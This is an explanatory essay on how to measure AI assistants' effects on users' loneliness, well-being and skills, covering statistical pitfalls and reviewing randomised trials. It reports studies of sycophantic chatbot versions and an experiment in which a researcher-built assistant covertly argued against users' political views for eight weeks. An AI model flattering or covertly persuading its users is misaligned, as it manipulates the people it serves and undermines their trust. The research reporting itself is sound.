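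MIT Media Lab leaves part of the choice to its readers. It doesn't name a best model and lets people concentrate on the areas they care about. Its criteria still contain judgements. For example, pet names count against an assistant in emotional conversations, even though some users would enjoy them.

One option is to let users set their own goals, as some therapy measures already do. In PSYCHLOPS, a British questionnaire, patients describe their main problem in their own words and rate how much it affects them before and after therapy. Goal attainment scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968, rates results on five levels from −2 to +2, where 0 is the expected result. Someone who drinks every evening might write down in advance that drinking on three evenings a week would count as 0, and not drinking at all as +2. An assistant could help its users write such goals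 and ask about them three months later.

People who choose easy goals will reach them more often, so a raw average means little. A company could largely avoid this problem by asking users for their goals before randomly assigning them different versions of the assistant. Each group would then have about the same mix of easy and hard goals, and the company could compare the share of people in each group who reached theirs without deciding what those goals should be. For goals such as learning Spanish, it should also use a test, since the Turkish pupils would have given themselves good marks.

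Personal goals answer the objection well when people know what they want from an assistant, but they help less with harms that users don't expect. Someone who asks for help with her essays is unlikely to list being able to write one alone next year as a goal. A person with an eating disorder may choose weight loss as her goal, and an assistant that helped her reach it would get a high score. To catch such cases, a company would have to check for some harms that users had not named. It could limit these to a few that almost nobody wants, such as a serious worsening of depression. A company doesn't need a theory of the good life to prefer the version of an assistant that leaves fewer users severely depressed.

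## Why changes in users cannot simply be credited to the assistant

Once a company has chosen a measure, the simplest study is to give it to users twice and compare the scores. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) describes such a study, in which the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and heard back from 624 of them in September. Of the four measures of well-being, only how capable people felt got significantly worse. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, reports that this score fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and fell three times as much among people aged 18 to 24.

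An assistant that takes over part of people's work could well make them feel less capable. But many young people start a course or a new job in September, and a beginner among experienced colleagues may feel less capable whatever software she uses. Anthropic had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, and it did not test anyone's skills. It found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the decline. That counts a little against Claude as the cause, though a change in how people used it could still matter.

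### Lonely people and chatbots

Loneliness can lead to chatbot use as well as follow from it. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* In each survey, 26 to 30% said they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for company or advice on a life decision. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more in this way four months later. So even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, we should expect people who use them for company to be lonelier than those who don't.

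Folk and Dunn also found a link in the other direction: people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. This link appeared only when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is closer to a person's stable self-image, so any effect should show up first in feelings of isolation, which change more easily. That is plausible, but an effect found on only one of two measures could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, which usually means that researchers did not commit to them in advance.

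Some events could make a person lonelier and also lead her to use a chatbot. After a breakup, for example, a woman may have nobody to talk to in the evenings and start talking to an assistant. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, house moves, new relationships and new babies. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that breakups tended to be followed by weaker social connection, but that major life events did not predict more chatbot use. An event must affect both social connection and chatbot use to create a false link between them, so these events probably do not explain the results. However, surveys four months apart could miss a three-week burst of chatbot use, and no questionnaire covers every relevant event, such as a slow falling-out with a friend.

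### Bad weeks that pass

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people measured at an extreme to score closer to average next time, with no treatment. It has two sources. Some people get an extreme score partly because of how they happened to answer that day, and others really are having an unusually bad week. If the average and the spread of scores stay the same, the expected second score is

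$$E[x_2] = \mu + r\,(x_1 - \mu)$$

Here $x_1$ is the first score, $\mu$ is the average and $r$ is the correlation between first and second scores. De Jong and colleagues, whose meta-analysis of progress feedback found an average benefit of 0.15, give a correlation of 0.69 between patients' first and last scores. Suppose loneliness scores have the same correlation, an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. People who start at 55 are 1.5 standard deviations worse than average, and their expected second score is

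$$40 + 0.69 \times (55 - 40) \approx 50.3$$

They improve by about 4.7 points, or 0.47 standard deviations, without any help. That is three times the average benefit of progress feedback.

A company that adds a loneliness coach to its assistant and offers it to the loneliest sixth of its users could easily mistake regression to the mean for success. If scores follow a bell curve, this group starts about 1.5 standard deviations worse than average, so it will improve by about 0.47 standard deviations even if the coach is useless. The least lonely sixth will get worse by the same amount. Someone who plotted both groups might conclude that the assistant helps lonely people and harms those who aren't lonely.

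The average over all users does not regress in this way, because those who get better and those who get worse cancel out. But an assistant's users may be self-selected. People often look for help when they feel worst, so new users of a mental health app will tend to improve after they sign up, even without the app's help. This is probably part of the reason people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved without the chatbot.

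Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by measuring people twice before they start using the assistant, choosing the group by the first score and measuring improvement from the second. Most of the luck in the first score will have gone by the second measurement. But if someone's low mood lasts three months and they start using the assistant in the second month, their recovery will still look like a benefit of the assistant, even if it would have happened anyway.

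### A new model and new users

The assistant may also change between two surveys. Huxiu reports that in the spring, 8% of women's conversations with Claude and 2.6% of men's contained clearly flattering replies. By September the figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, a drop Anthropic thinks may be partly due to its work to make its models less flattering. If flattery affects how people feel about themselves, Claude's effect on users may have changed between Anthropic's two surveys. An unchanged score could then mean that Claude has no effect, or that harm from the older version and benefit from the newer one cancelled out.

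Outside researchers may not know that a model has changed. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play characters such as friends, mentors or romantic partners. They surveyed 439 of these users again about a year later. The first round ran from September 2024 to September 2025 and the second from August 2025 to May 2026, so participants may have used several versions of the product. The researchers had no access to the platform's update records and list this among the study's limitations.

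The mix of users also changes. Suppose an assistant has ten million users with an average loneliness score of 40, and a popular new voice feature attracts five million more with an average of 43. The overall average rises to 41 although nobody has become lonelier. A company can avoid this by following the same people, but only if they keep answering. In Zhang's study, average agreement with the statement "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, about a third of a standard deviation. People with lower well-being at the start were more likely to answer the second survey, which may account for some of that fall.

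### Deliberate use and amount of use

Anthropic's main finding comes from comparing users with one another in March. Anthropic asked people how deliberately they used AI, for instance whether they had chosen to use it and felt in control of how much they used it. Deliberate use correlated with all four measures of well-being: self-knowledge (0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). Usage records showed that time spent on Claude.ai, days of use and number of conversations had almost no correlation with any of these measures. Even the heaviest 5% of users did not report significantly lower well-being, although that group was small.

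The comparison between how people use an assistant and how much they use it favours deliberate use, because people rated both their deliberateness and their well-being in the same survey. Someone who tends to agree with positive statements about herself will score high on both. When Anthropic adjusted for this tendency, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but the other two weakened. The amount of use came from logs, which answering habits can't affect, but the logs cover only Claude. A person who spends five hours a day on ChatGPT and ten minutes on Claude would count as a light user, so the amount of use may still matter.

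The direction of causation is also unclear. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel cut off from others may open an assistant without thinking when they could have asked a friend. In both cases, well-being would affect use. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives the more they used it, but people with higher incomes may both use it more and be more satisfied. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the study cannot show whether AI use affects well-being, well-being affects AI use, or something else affects both.

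Europa Press reports that Anthropic is working on a feature that lets people tell Claude how they want to interact with it, so that it remembers their preferences. If deliberate use is mainly a sign that someone's life is going well, encouraging it will do little for people's well-being, though the feature may still be worth having for its own sake.

*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports other objections from outside experts. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that Anthropic could fairly easily have used validated questionnaires instead of writing its own. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson noted the company's conflict of interest but thought the results matched his own observations. Faisal also mentions a Harvard-led study from January 2026 in which people who used AI daily were 30% more likely to have moderate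 depression. The two studies' findings on heavy use seem to conflict, but Anthropic compared Claude users with one another, and depression might lead people to use AI every day.

Random assignment does not remove this problem if researchers then compare people by how much they chose to use the assistant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 981 participants to different versions of a chatbot but let them choose how much to use it. Participants who used it more were lonelier at the end, whichever version they had.

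### Whether use comes first

A cause has to come before its effect. Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can therefore check whether earlier use predicts later well-being among people who started out equally well. This is a lagged panel model, and its simplest form is

$$W_2 = a\,W_1 + c\,U_1 + e$$

where $W$ is well-being, $U$ is use, the subscripts give the survey, and $e$ is everything else. The coefficient $c$ is the lagged link between use and well-being. Researchers can fit a second equation in which well-being predicts later use, as a test of reverse causation.

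Zhang and colleagues fitted a version that also included use at the second survey:

$$W_2 = a\,W_1 + c\,U_1 + b\,U_2 + e$$

They did this separately for three kinds of engagement with chatbots: how much the chatbots were part of a person's daily life, how much she used them for companionship, and how much she told them about herself. The direct lagged links were between −0.03 and −0.04, and none was statistically significant. On average, someone whose engagement was one standard deviation higher at the start had well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later than someone with the same starting well-being and later engagement.

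They nevertheless say in their subtitle that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being". They base this on an indirect path, in which people who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavy use at that point was associated with lower well-being. The indirect links were −0.02 to −0.03 and just reached significance. A harm that builds up through continued use would produce this pattern, so the small direct links do not refute such a harm. But the second step compares use and well-being in the same survey. A man who became depressed a month before the second survey and then turned to his chatbot would contribute to the same result.

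The same difficulty affects the explanation that chatbots replace time with other people. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But they measured time with others only in the second survey, so all three measurements come from the same point in time. Chatbots may take time away from friends and leave people lonely, or unhappy people may see their friends less and use chatbots instead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two surveys cannot fully capture how use and well-being affect each other, and recommend three or more surveys or continuous records of use.

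Near-zero links also do not show that the chatbots are harmless. For engagement in daily life, the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.12 to 0.06. The time between surveys also matters, because an effect that appears within two weeks and then levels off may be hard to see a year later. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in a randomised trial that two weeks without AI slightly reduced loneliness.

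Even a clear lagged link can be false, because a single score at the start is an imperfect measure of how lonely someone usually is. Suppose chatbots have no effect and nobody's usual loneliness ever changes. Loneliness scores a year apart correlate by 0.69, and each correlates by 0.25 with chatbot use because lonely people use chatbots more. With all scores in standard deviations, a lagged panel model would give

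$$c = \frac{0.25 - 0.69 \times 0.25}{1 - 0.25^2} \approx 0.08$$

This would look like a small harm, though larger than any of the direct links in Zhang's study. To see where it comes from, suppose a heavy chatbot user and a non-user both score 55 for loneliness. Heavy users are lonelier on average, so 55 is more likely to be close to the heavy user's normal level, while the non-user is more likely to have had a bad week. A year later, the non-user's score will probably have fallen further. In the model, this difference appears as an effect of the chatbot, but it is regression to the mean, because each person's score tends to return towards the average of their own group. A company that matched users with equally lonely non-users would make the same mistake.

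### Comparing people with themselves

One way to deal with lasting differences between people is to compare each person with her own average:

$$L_{it} - \bar{L}_i = \beta\,(U_{it} - \bar{U}_i) + e_{it}$$

Suppose that, over a study, Maria averages ten hours a week with an assistant and a loneliness score of 50, while Joan averages two hours and a score of 34. Comparing the two women suggests two more points of loneliness for each extra hour of use. But if Maria scores 51 in weeks when she uses the assistant for fourteen hours, comparing those weeks with her own average suggests only a quarter of a point per hour. Much of the gap between her and Joan would then come from something else, such as shyness or living alone.

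This comparison removes the influence of anything that stays the same during the study, even if nobody has measured it, but not the influence of things that change. If Maria's sister moves abroad in March, Maria may become lonelier and use the assistant more that month, so the two will rise together in her record. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a lonely week may lead her to use the assistant more. Researchers can compare one month's use with the next month's loneliness, which helps show which came first but requires many more surveys.

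The comparison will also miss harm that has already happened. A programmer who lost the habit of reading code two years ago, and has used an assistant for the same number of hours ever since, shows no change to analyse.

Anthropic checked whether people whose use of Claude changed over the six months also changed in well-being, and found that mostly they did not. This is better evidence than the correlations from March, because a person's temperament and upbringing are the same in both surveys. But with 624 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.11 or larger, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. Anthropic also points out that some people may benefit from using AI more while others suffer, and the average would hide both effects.

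### Clinics with different patients

Health services face a similar problem when they use outcome scores to compare clinics. A clinic in a poor district may treat people who are more severely ill, so its results will look worse even if its therapists are excellent. Case-mix adjustment compares each clinic's results with those expected for patients like its own.

Suppose that across the country 60% of patients with mild problems recover and 40% of those with severe problems do.

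| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with severe problems | 80% | 20% |
| Expected recovery rate | 44% | 56% |
| Actual recovery rate | 46% | 54% |
| Difference | +2 points | −2 points |

Clinic B has the higher recovery rate, but clinic A does better with the patients it has. Real adjustments use a statistical model with more characteristics, such as age, employment and how long the person has been ill. The expected curve in Lambert's system is a similar adjustment for a single patient, but it uses only the starting score.

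Anyone who compares the users of two assistants needs to at least adjust for differences in who uses them. A companion app and a programming tool attract very different people, and their users' average loneliness scores mainly reflect that. Adjustment can change a result a great deal. When Anthropic compared how often Claude flattered women and men, it found a gap of 6.1 percentage points. Women used Claude more for emotional and creative conversations, and adjusting for conversation type reduced the gap to 2.3 points.

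Adjustment accounts only for measured characteristics. Two clinics' patients may look equally ill on paper even though many at one clinic are going through a divorce. Adjustment can also remove part of the effect it is meant to reveal. If an assistant makes people see their friends less, and an analyst compares only users who see their friends equally often, the results will leave out any loneliness caused this way. Analysts can avoid this problem by adjusting only for what was already true before people started using the assistant.

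### Launches in stages

Companies often launch a feature in one country before another. This gives researchers a comparison that does not depend on which users wanted the feature. Imagine that an assistant gains the ability to remember earlier conversations in Spain in March and in Portugal in June. Between February and May, average loneliness rises from 40 to 41 among users in Spain and from 42 to 42.6 among users in Portugal. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

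$$(41 - 40) - (42.6 - 42) = 0.4 \text{ points}$$

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It does not matter that the Portuguese users were lonelier to begin with, and anything that affects both countries equally, such as the end of winter, cancels out. Users' loneliness cannot cause an earlier launch, so reverse causation is much less of a worry.

The method assumes that loneliness would have changed equally in both countries without the feature. A strike or heatwave in one country would break this assumption, as would launching first where the product is growing fastest. Canada and Australia would be a poor pair because their seasons are opposite. Researchers can check whether loneliness changed equally in both countries in earlier months. If it did, the assumption is more believable, but this does not prove it.

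The estimate is also an average over everyone in the country, including people who never use the feature. If one user in ten turns it on and nobody else is affected, an average effect of 0.4 points means an average of 4 points among those who use it. An effect of half a point on them would shrink to 0.05 in the overall average, and ordinary differences between countries would hide it. Once the feature has reached every country, no comparison group is left, so the method is of little use for measuring effects that take years. It also measures only the effect of the feature, not of the assistant as a whole, and most countries have already had AI assistants for several years, so nobody can now launch them there in stages.

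A company could strengthen the comparison by choosing the order of the countries at random. But with only a dozen countries, chance could still put the lonelier ones first, just as the four Dutch centres in Bovendeerd's trial may have differed for reasons unrelated to feedback. Randomly assigning individual users would largely solve this, because with a million people in each group, people who are shy, recently divorced or having a bad week would be almost equally common in both.

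## What randomised experiments over weeks have found

Researchers have run three kinds of randomised experiment on AI assistants. Giving some people an assistant shows what happens when people start using one. Taking it away from some existing users shows how it has been affecting them. Giving people different versions shows which is better, though both might be worse than no assistant.

Most of these trials have lasted two to four weeks. Several found no significant effect on loneliness or well-being, which could mean that the assistant had no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one.

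### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant result when there is a real effect. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about this many people:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed. A trial needs about 700 people per group to detect $d = 0.15$, the average benefit of progress feedback, and about 1,570 per group to detect $d = 0.10$.

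Researchers can manage with fewer people if they measure everyone before the trial starts. Final loneliness scores vary mostly because some people were lonelier than others to begin with. Baseline adjustment removes this variation by comparing each person's final score with the one her first score predicts. If $r$ is the correlation between first and final scores, the number needed falls to

$$n_{\text{adjusted}} = n\,(1 - r^2)$$

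Among the therapy patients in de Jong's meta-analysis, starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.69. The correlation can be higher in a short trial of ordinary adults. In the four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end with a coefficient of 0.88, which suggests a correlation of about 0.88.

| Effect size | No adjustment | $r = 0.69$ | $r = 0.88$ |
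|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 170 per group | 90 | 40 |
| 0.15 | 700 | 370 | 160 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 820 | 350 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 21,000 | 8,900 |

### Giving people a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers friendships and belonging. In the first two weekly surveys, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, but this difference had disappeared by day 21.

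The analysis covered 78 Replika users and 77 word-game players, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about $d = 0.45$. The trial is therefore evidence against a large effect of Replika in either direction, but it could easily have missed a small one.

The study also gives another reason to be careful about asking users what a chatbot has done for them. People who thought of Replika as more humanlike also said it had helped their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day, but their social health scores were unrelated to how humanlike they thought it was.

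Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, added a comparison with a person. They divided 296 first-term university students into three groups, which spent two weeks either texting a chatbot called Sam every day, texting a randomly chosen fellow first-year every day, or writing a one-sentence diary entry every day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam worked no better than the diary, although the researchers had designed it to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend.

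Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A simpler explanation is that a fellow first-year may become a friend, and the students with human partners were most likely to keep texting after the study. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, says that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. With about 100 students per group, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit from Sam.

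Chatbots do seem to help briefly. In the 2024 paper *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing, and reported how lonely they felt straight afterwards. Li told 404 Media that people feel better when researchers ask them right after a conversation. Her students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary. A company that surveyed people as they closed the app would have recorded this improvement but missed that their loneliness was unchanged two weeks later.

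*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial at several universities of a tool built to improve well-being. Students' loneliness fell slightly faster over a semester with the tool than without it, but the standardised coefficient was only −0.03 and just reached statistical significance. Loneliness also fell in the control group, as new students usually make friends.

Results differ more sharply among trials that give people AI while they learn something. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without AI raised their share of correct answers from 31% to 56% in a single study session. Students with AI scored another 7 points higher, an effect size of 0.28, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. Cheating may explain some of the first gain, because students with AI were more likely to break the rules on that test.

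*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two trials with the opposite result. In one, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In the other, a trial of 120 people, those who studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The difference may depend on how much of the thinking people leave to the AI. People who asked it for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it do the work, but they chose how to use it, and stronger students may be more likely to ask for explanations. The Turkish school experiment is better evidence on this question because the researchers decided which pupils got hints and which got answers.

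### Taking ChatGPT away

In a deactivation experiment, randomly chosen existing users stop using a product for a time. Zhao and colleagues ran one between May and July 2026 with 625 American ChatGPT users. They asked 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319, the control group, to give them up for one day. Even the control group gave up assistants briefly so that both groups would feel they were in the same experiment. This reduces demand effects, which arise when people give the answers they think the researchers want. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

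Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, that is about one point if the standard deviation is 10. The fourteen-day group also saw people in person more often (0.18) and felt more supported by others (0.10). Their emotional state, broader well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think that an assistant can replace human contact just by being useful, even when people don't use it as a companion. For example, someone might ask it for a recipe instead of ringing her mother. In 8% of the written comments, people described asking other people things they would otherwise have asked an AI.

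The result is fragile, though. Zhao and colleagues preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, but then departed from the plan. They had intended to compare loneliness at the end of the two weeks, adjusted for loneliness at the start. Their main analysis instead combines all the surveys taken along the way and also adjusts for characteristics such as age. They disclose this change and report that an analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size and direction.

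Using more surveys is a sensible way to reduce noise, but the p-value was 0.028, not far below the threshold of 0.05. If the p-value is two-sided, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.19. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3. If the true effect is 0.10, an exact repeat would reach significance only about six times in ten.

Two weeks after the experiment, 442 people answered another survey. The fourteen-day group was less lonely than the control group by 0.16. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives (0.18 each), which had not been the case when the experiment ended. The gain in competence fits Anthropic's survey, in which Claude users felt slightly less capable after six months. People in the fourteen-day group said they were using AI less than before, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant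 difference between the groups.

That mismatch may mean that people who had earned $80 for giving up AI felt they ought to report some benefit. But then they would probably have reported better moods as well, and they did not. The records are also too noisy to rule out a real drop in use.

The experiment probably left out the people who depend on AI most, because participants had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week. Among participants, loneliness fell more in those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while hours of daily use made no difference. We would expect the link with account age if harm builds up slowly over years of use, although people who signed up early may differ in other ways.

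### Comparing versions

Developers usually have to decide how an assistant should behave rather than whether people should have one, so they need trials that compare versions of the assistant.

Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, compared text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice in ChatGPT. Participants used it for at least five minutes a day for a month and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Average loneliness fell slightly, but every participant had a chatbot, so the fall may have had another cause, such as the season. The differences between groups were tiny. People who talked about personal topics ended up about 0.04 standard deviations lonelier than those with a free choice, and both voices seemed to reduce loneliness by a similar amount compared with text.

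Fang and colleagues' comparison of voice and text is flawed because it adjusts for daily time spent with the chatbot, which the voices themselves raised from 4.4 minutes to 5.6 and 6.2. The adjusted comparison therefore leaves out any effect of the extra minutes, and the text and voice users it matches on usage time may be different kinds of people. A developer choosing between text and voice would want the unadjusted difference.

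*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more precise trial. The researchers altered the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that tried hard to befriend the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

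The friendly versions had no measurable effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). They also did not significantly affect social health, which combined loneliness and social connection (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small differences over a month.

On scales from 0 to 100, however, users of the friendly versions were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. People rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Ratings of single conversations, which developers commonly use in training, would therefore exaggerate how much people like a friendly assistant once they are used to it.

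Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to like their assistant less while becoming sadder to part from it, which they consider a sign of dependence. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The friendly versions produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people who used them. This effect does not appear in the average scores for emotional health, and it may or may not lead to harm after the month ends.

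*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 American adults discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no AI conversations. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, $d = 0.20$). They were also closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice ($d = 0.19$). They spent as much time with other people as before.

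Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI makes friends seem like harder work by comparison. If so, the dissatisfaction is partly response shift, since people would be judging the same friends by a higher standard. The dissatisfaction could still matter if people later stopped confiding in those friends. The evidence is moderately strong, but the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main one, and they chose dilemmas in which agreement was likely to do damage, such as whether to end a friendship. Three of the four main outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself) did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral versions.

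Comparing versions of an assistant in a trial can also show that a new feature did not cause a change in users. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. People's sense of closeness to the model and their view of its competence changed over the five days mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. A company that had tested only the version with memory could have attributed the change to memory.

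Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group, to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of $d = 0.30$. For a single outcome, about 230 per group would have been enough. They needed more because they tested many outcomes and set a stricter threshold for significance to avoid false positives. Any company that tracks a dozen measures of its users' lives needs larger groups for the same reason.

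A conversation with an AI assistant can change what people do without changing their well-being. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being did not differ from the control group's (−0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04).

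People who followed the advice felt better than people who did not, but the same was true among people who had only received suggestions about their hobbies. The difference therefore doesn't prove that the advice works, because people who act on advice may be more ready to change something in their lives. Luettgau and colleagues also checked for individual harm. They found that about 6 to 8% of participants got clearly worse on short depression and anxiety questionnaires, and that the rate was similar whatever people had talked about.

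### Eight weeks against one conversation

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether two months of conversations with an AI assistant change people's opinions more than a single conversation does. The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They built their own assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

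Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single conversation of open persuasion moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, which could be due to chance, and by 21 points with open persuasion.

Most of the covert group heard very little persuasion. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it at all. The share would have been higher still if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics to the app in the last few weeks. We can estimate the effect on those the assistant did reach. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so if the others were unaffected, the average effect on those it reached was

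$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

That is only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. One reason is that a passing remark is a weak argument. The assistant's sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Another is that the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, and such effects fade. In an earlier test on the same platform, a conversation about social media shifted opinions by 0.17 at first, but the shift had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later.

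Repetition did not seem to make the assistant more persuasive either. The weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. People whose usual topics gave the assistant more openings to persuade them had over twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose topics gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. So eight weeks of use can affect people less than a ten-minute session if the part that affects them is rare or brief. To predict long-term effects from a single session, a developer has to know how often users encounter the behaviour and how long its effect lasts. Other effects may still accumulate, particularly those that depend on practice, such as changes in a programmer's ability to read code.

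The trial also shows how much baseline scores can improve precision. The 0.034 estimate had a standard error (its typical chance error) of 0.018. A simple comparison of the same 2,566 people's final answers would have had a standard error of about 0.040, and would have needed nearly five times as many people to match the trial's precision. The improvement presumably comes from accounting for what people had said before the experiment.

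### Why the designs disagree

Giving people a chatbot did not make them measurably lonelier, while taking ChatGPT away made people slightly less lonely. Sample size explains part of this disagreement. The last column of the table below shows the effect each trial had an 80% chance of detecting, calculated from its published precision where possible and otherwise from its group sizes.

| Trial | Comparison | Result | Detectable effect |
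|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Loneliness: not significant | 0.45 |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot or diary | Loneliness: no benefit | 0.40 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or 1 day without AI | Loneliness: −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly or cold versions | Emotional health: 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral version | Social satisfaction: −0.20 | 0.21 |
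| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice or talk about hobbies | Well-being: −0.02 | 0.08 |

The trials of Replika and Sam would usually have failed to detect an effect of 0.10, so their results are compatible with both the deactivation experiment's findings and a small benefit from chatbots.

The trials also changed different things. Ten minutes a day with Replika adds a conversation and takes little away. Removing every AI assistant from someone who uses them for work, shopping and cooking changes dozens of small decisions, some of which then involve another person. The participants' experience with AI differed too. People given a chatbot in a trial may have used it for only three weeks, while people who give up ChatGPT may have had years to build habits around it. As AI use becomes nearly universal, trials that give it to newcomers will cover a shrinking and unusual group.

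Taking an assistant away is also not the exact reverse of giving someone one. Somebody who gives up AI for two weeks may ring friends for help because she hasn't yet found another tool. After a year, she might have gone back to search engines and cookery books. But the difference in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks, so the experiment may have ended before the full effect appeared.

Kirk's trial, which compared friendly and cold versions, does not contradict the deactivation experiment, because both versions could have displaced the same amount of human contact. A company that only compares versions of its assistant can keep choosing the better one without learning that all of them make users lonelier. To find that out, it would need to include a group of users who go without the assistant.

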